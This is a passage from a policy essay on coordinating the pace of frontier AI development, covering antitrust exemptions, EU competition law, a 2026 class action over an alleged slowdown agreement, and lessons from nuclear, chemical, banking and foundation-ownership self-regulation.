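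Congress set a precedent for a narrow exemption in 2015 with a law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information or assistance meant to prevent or reduce the risks of advanced AI. The government could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea, but the draft does not mention pausing. To allow pauses, he would amend the 1993 research law to permit limits on output that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

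Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

The simplest legal solution, though the most ambitious politically, is for Congress to require every leading developer to stop when its models cross a danger threshold. Companies that stopped would be obeying the law, so nobody could accuse them of conspiring. They also would not need to trust each other, because the state would enforce the limit. In June Felstead considered this the cleanest answer but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's legislative outline would take the same approach.

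### The position in Europe

An American waiver would not protect companies from European competition law, which applies to agreements that affect the European market wherever companies sign them and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

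European law, however, is more open to a public-interest defence. An agreement can qualify for an exemption if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers with over 90 per cent of the market to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the benefit to the environment. AI developers could argue that their customers would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. They would have to show that the danger was real and that a milder measure would not be enough, which is difficult when evaluators disagree about the size of the risk.

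Europe also has a block exemption, a regulation that approves whole categories of joint research in advance. It is based on the assumption that companies bring new products to market sooner when they combine their skills, so it suits shared safety research much better than an agreement to slow down.

The European Union has avoided part of the problem by legislating. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report to regulators. These duties raise the minimum safety standard for all such companies at once without an agreement between rivals, although they do not set the pace of development.

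### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) under American antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in the federal court for northern California, want triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial. They hope to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

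The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their account, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the scheme back to the July petition.

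The plaintiffs also present Amodei's written statement that some conversations would need a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk. Altman then said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan. The plaintiffs present this as proof of intent.

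Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' most useful evidence because it describes contact between rivals, not just agreement with an essay. But work with rivals on testing or security could be lawful. The public replies are weaker evidence. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction without promising to do anything, and a court would have to find a commitment in those words. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. OpenAI paused training two days after they sued, but a containment failure at OpenAI explains the pause without any agreement between rivals.

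The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. The plaintiffs' position therefore allows the two routes in Felstead's table that involve no private agreement: voluntary pausing and a legal requirement.

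The case was less than three months old in early December 2026, and such lawsuits often take longer than that to reach a first ruling on whether they can proceed. If a judge lets it go ahead, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the slowdown. Those messages would indicate better than any speech whether the companies' leaders wanted mutual restraint and planned to keep to it.

The White House Accord, which all four companies signed 11 days after the plaintiffs sued, avoids most of this legal risk because each company applies the controls to itself and the accord sets no limit on pace.

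### Who should set the pace

Critics of the exemption suspect the companies want protection from competition more than protection from AI. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The Trump administration used the term "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would make it harder for others to catch up. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were seeking safety regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

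A simple calculation supports the suspicion about moats. Suppose the leading company's models can complete tasks twice as long as its nearest rival's, and task length doubles every four months, so the rival is four months behind. If both companies accept a speed limit that doubles task length every eight months, the rival will be eight months behind, even though the leader's models still complete tasks only twice as long. A ceiling on capability would instead shrink the lead, because the leader would have to wait there while others caught up. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, and wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage.

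The danger may still be real. A speed limit can protect both the public and the leading company, and leaders may agree to one only if they gain something from it. But the government could ask for more in return. For example, it could set a ceiling for a fixed period, or exempt companies far below the frontier so that the agreement doesn't hold back new entrants.

Ferguson's argument is less convincing, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to want both a law and an exemption. Legislation may take years, and the exemption would let rivals prepare in the meantime. The companies' sincerity would be easier to judge if Congress offered them binding limits without an exemption. Companies that mainly wanted safety should accept, while those that wanted to control the terms would probably object.

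In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a sincere company. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and blames a handful of unregulated companies competing for customers and investors. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and argues for taking Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

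Self-regulation would let the companies make decisions that normally belong to a government, including how much danger is acceptable, how long the public waits for new medicines, and which competitors have to join. People outside the agreement would bear many of the consequences without a vote on those decisions. Even an honest company could set the wrong pace, because it would be judging its own products.

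Amodei's proposals contain part of his reply to Karpf. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it time to decide. His November outline would put the limits in legislation, where Congress could change them. Felstead also rejects a general exemption for AI developers, and wants any mechanism to include conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. These answers meet Karpf's objection only if legislators write the limits themselves. Anthropic has more expertise than Congress and more money than most of its critics, so it could greatly influence the details.

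If companies don't regulate themselves, there may be no regulation for some time, and some companies argue that the danger is too urgent for such a delay. A government-supervised agreement with published terms and an expiry date would address part of that concern, but it would bind only the companies that chose to join. Zuckerberg, for example, has rejected a coordinated slowdown, whereas a law could bind Meta without his consent.

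## Evidence from other industries

Other industries have long had risk officers, companies owned by foundations, investors with shares in several competitors, and self-regulation among rivals. Researchers have had decades to study the results, although few of the companies involved faced technical change as rapid as AI's.

### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey stricter federal ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

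The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. The two weeks on site alone took about 40 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic.

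INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5. A 1 is the best grade, and a 5 means the margin of safety has shrunk substantially. At an annual conference, INPO's president would take the utilities' chief executives into a private room and tell them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

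The meeting gives chief executives a strong reason to hear bad news before their peers do. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal units (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Claims Journal, 2010).

INPO's ratings also affect insurance premiums. The utilities insure each other against damage to their plants through a mutual company, which sees the ratings and charges the best-rated plants less. INPO can suspend a member that ignores its findings, though as of 2007 it had never needed to. A suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance and might have trouble operating.

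The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a nuclear plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, keeps its reports private but alerts the NRC to serious problems. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then criticised the company's reopening plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

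Safety at US nuclear plants improved after the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most had none by 2007, and workers' collective radiation dose fell by a factor of seven. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because federal regulation also changed after the Three Mile Island accident and every nuclear utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. INPO's inspections also missed problems at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a badly corroded reactor vessel head was found in 2002. INPO named shortfalls in the plant's safety culture as a cause.

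Most of what INPO asked for was also profitable. The typical nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output in the early 1980s and more than 91 per cent by 2007, partly by avoiding emergency shutdowns, which also let it sell more electricity. An AI developer that delays a model loses sales, so INPO's record is better evidence for joint work on containment and monitoring than for a joint slowdown.

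Drawing on Rees, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) attributes the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to its small membership, regulation that limited competition between members, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 1996 deregulation was exposing utilities to more competition, which NRC (1996) described as a test for both INPO and the regulator. INPO reported in 2007 that utilities were still sharing safety information even where they competed.

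The utilities also believed that an accident at one would hurt them all. Rees found that each had operated in isolation before 1979, but the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the whole industry from expanding for more than three decades. INPO still makes this argument to newcomers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place warns that a significant event at any plant creates problems for all of them. He also says INPO has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors.

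AI developers are few, like the utilities, but so far their fortunes depend less on one another. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, did not stop Astra from attracting more subscribers than OpenAI could serve. Developers also have more to keep secret from a visiting inspector than utilities do. The oil-spill commission expected the same problem in offshore drilling, where companies' technology varies more than in nuclear power.

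### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. It includes more than 100 management practices but lets each company choose its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

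King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were dirtier than comparable companies that did not. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2.

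Members may have differed from non-members in other ways that slowed their progress. A separate analysis compared each company's performance with that of its branch of the industry. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that membership helped. They suggest that it made careless companies look like careful ones.

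Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this problem more directly in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They predicted whether a company would join partly from conditions at its other plants, such as how much of their pollution was subject to strict federal rules. These conditions should affect the decision to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. In some versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent.

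The same researchers found that membership did reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Using a second method, they estimated 0.66, or about 15 per cent. Companies may have worked harder on accidents because an explosion damages their own plant and stops production, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, the code worked only where members bore part of the harm themselves.

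The trade association later added outside audits, which became mandatory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

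The audits were poorly suited to reducing emissions. Companies had to show they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, an earlier draft of the emissions study). The audits may also have come too late to add much, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the code's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

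AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because each developer sets its own thresholds. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without learning whether the framework was strict enough. The White House Accord requires outside assessment but sets no maximum level of risk.

Responsible Care may even have weakened the shared fear that led chemical companies to create it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care was in place. This protected careful companies from the mistakes of careless ones, but it also gave each company less reason to worry about what the others were doing. An AI safety body that reassured the public without making models safer could have the same effects.

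The two industries differed in several ways that could explain their results:

| Feature | Nuclear power | Chemicals | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | A handful at the frontier |
| Common fate after an accident | Strong | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | Moderate so far |
| Penalty behind the self-regulation | Closure by the NRC, or loss of insurance | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None in the White House Accord |
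| Cost of being careful | Low, since safe plants produce more | Varied | Low for some controls, high for a long pause |
| Foreign rivals | None for most customers | Many | Chinese developers |

Two industries are too few to show which feature was decisive. The most likely is the regulator, because both industries had peer pressure but only INPO could turn to a regulator with the power to shut a member down. Legislators could give AI developers a similar regulator, but they could not remove foreign competition, which utilities never had to consider when they closed an unsafe reactor.

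### Banks with strong risk officers

Banks provide the best statistical evidence on separate risk functions, the second line of defence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 74 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and worked with a board risk committee that met often.

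Banks with higher risk-control scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) during the crisis. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* finds that, from 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

Measuring the score first makes it less likely that low risk caused strong controls. But a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would explain only part of the low risk. Banks that had no choice provide a better test. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of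 Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used these requirements as a natural experiment and found no effect of either on risk.

The two results are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much influence risk managers had, while the law could only require banks to have them. A bank that did not want a risk officer could appoint a weak one. AI developers could comply with the White House Accord in the same way.

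If strong controls raised banks' return on assets over the whole period, a bank did not need its rivals to adopt them first. Weak controls were then mainly a failure of management that a better board could have corrected, rather than a collective-action problem. The study is much less useful for judging what a risk officer would do about a danger to people outside the bank.

Banks did badly when the government relied on them to judge their own risk. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let global investment banks do much of their own risk assessment under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices.

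The US Navy has a more encouraging record. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank, killing 129 people, the Navy separated safety decisions from decisions about cost and schedule. Programme managers can choose only from designs that a technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. According to the oil-spill commission, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under this system. Better technology probably helped too. An AI developer could copy this structure, but its managers would face pressure from commercial rivals, which the Navy does not have.

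### Companies owned by foundations

Many large companies in northern Europe, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk in Denmark, belong to industrial foundations, nonprofit bodies that usually received their shares from a founder. OpenAI's structure resembles theirs more than Anthropic's does, because the OpenAI Foundation both owns shares and appoints directors.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies under different kinds of owner. Foundations kept their shares longer than other owners. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. *Industrial foundations live forever* (Copenhagen Business School, 2015), from the same research programme, reports that Danish industrial foundations live five times longer than other companies and do better in a crisis.

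The survival figure probably exaggerates the effect of ownership. A founder is more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already successful, so the comparison includes few of the start-ups that fail in their first years. Low turnover among managers could mean either that foundations are patient or that nobody removes a bad chief executive.

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the research, finds that foundation-owned companies also tend to pay well and dismiss staff less often, and that the model is financially sustainable. This is modest evidence that an adopting firm could replace workers more slowly than its rivals and survive. The review also warns that foundation ownership depends on a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

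Patience can make cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose the two companies play repeatedly and each would respond to a single defection by racing in every later round. A company that defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it will keep cooperating if it values each round's profit more than half as much as the previous round's. A foundation that plans decades ahead should easily meet that condition.

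But patience helps only if the competition will continue for a long time. A leader who expects the race to end in two years, with one company permanently ahead, has little future cooperation to lose by betraying a rival now. The rival must also be patient, and able to detect a betrayal soon after it happens.

Low debt may be the feature AI developers most lack. A company that owes little can wait out a bad year or a pause. But Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for computing power, even if its trustees were patient.

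### Investors who own all the rivals

When one company hurts another by racing, an investor who owns shares in both loses on one holding what it gains on the other. In the automation model, such an investor would want the same restraint as a monopolist. How much shared ownership changes a company's behavior depends on how much weight its managers give to their rival's profits.

Suppose managers in the prisoner's dilemma value each of their own points at 1 and each point their rival earns at f. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3f and racing 4 + f. If the rival races, holding back is worth 1 + 4f and racing 2 + 2f. In both cases, holding back is better when f is above one-half, so the managers would do it without any agreement or outside penalty.

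Shared ownership does not help when the harm falls only on the public. In the Deadlock table, f would have to be above 2, so managers would have to care more about the rival than about their own company. An investor who owned both companies equally would want them both to race. A fund with shares across the whole economy would do somewhat better because it would also bear losses to companies in other industries, but it would not bear the losses of people who own no shares.

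The best-known evidence comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) examined how ticket prices on each American route changed as the same large investors came to own more of the competing airlines. Prices rose where the overlap grew. The pattern held when the paper used only the ownership changes caused by a merger of two large investors, a merger that airline prices are unlikely to have influenced. The paper estimated that common ownership made tickets about 3 to 7 per cent more expensive on the average route.

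The finding prompted calls for antitrust action (*Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), but it remains in dispute. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone argue that the correlation comes from airlines' market shares, which are part of the formula used to measure common ownership, not from who owns the airlines. The original researchers reject the tests behind that argument.

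*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* finds that airfares rose when investors owned more of the competing airlines, but fell when the airlines' owners also held more shares in other industries. Holdings by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, were associated with lower fares. One possible reason is that an investor with shares in most of the economy also owns companies that buy plane tickets. By the same reasoning, the largest funds might want AI developers to be careful about disasters but still want powerful AI quickly, to benefit the other companies they own.

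Even if the airline effect is real, it is unclear how investors' interests influence the managers who set fares. Large funds rarely tell managers what to charge. They could influence managers through votes or pay, but at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic the founders can outvote them, and OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Pay would also have to change drastically, because an executive's own holdings would produce an f of one-half only if their percentage stake in the rival were half as large as their stake in their own company. Such shareholder arrangements would not cover Chinese developers unless the same investors also held influential stakes in them.

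Shared ownership would also hurt customers. Managers who care about a rival's profits have less reason to rush out a dangerous model, but also less reason to cut prices, improve their service or win over the rival's subscribers. This loss of competition is the harm described in the airline study. Investors who wanted only the safety benefit would have to ask for it specifically, for instance by making the same safety proposal at every developer they hold shares in while leaving decisions about prices and products to the companies.
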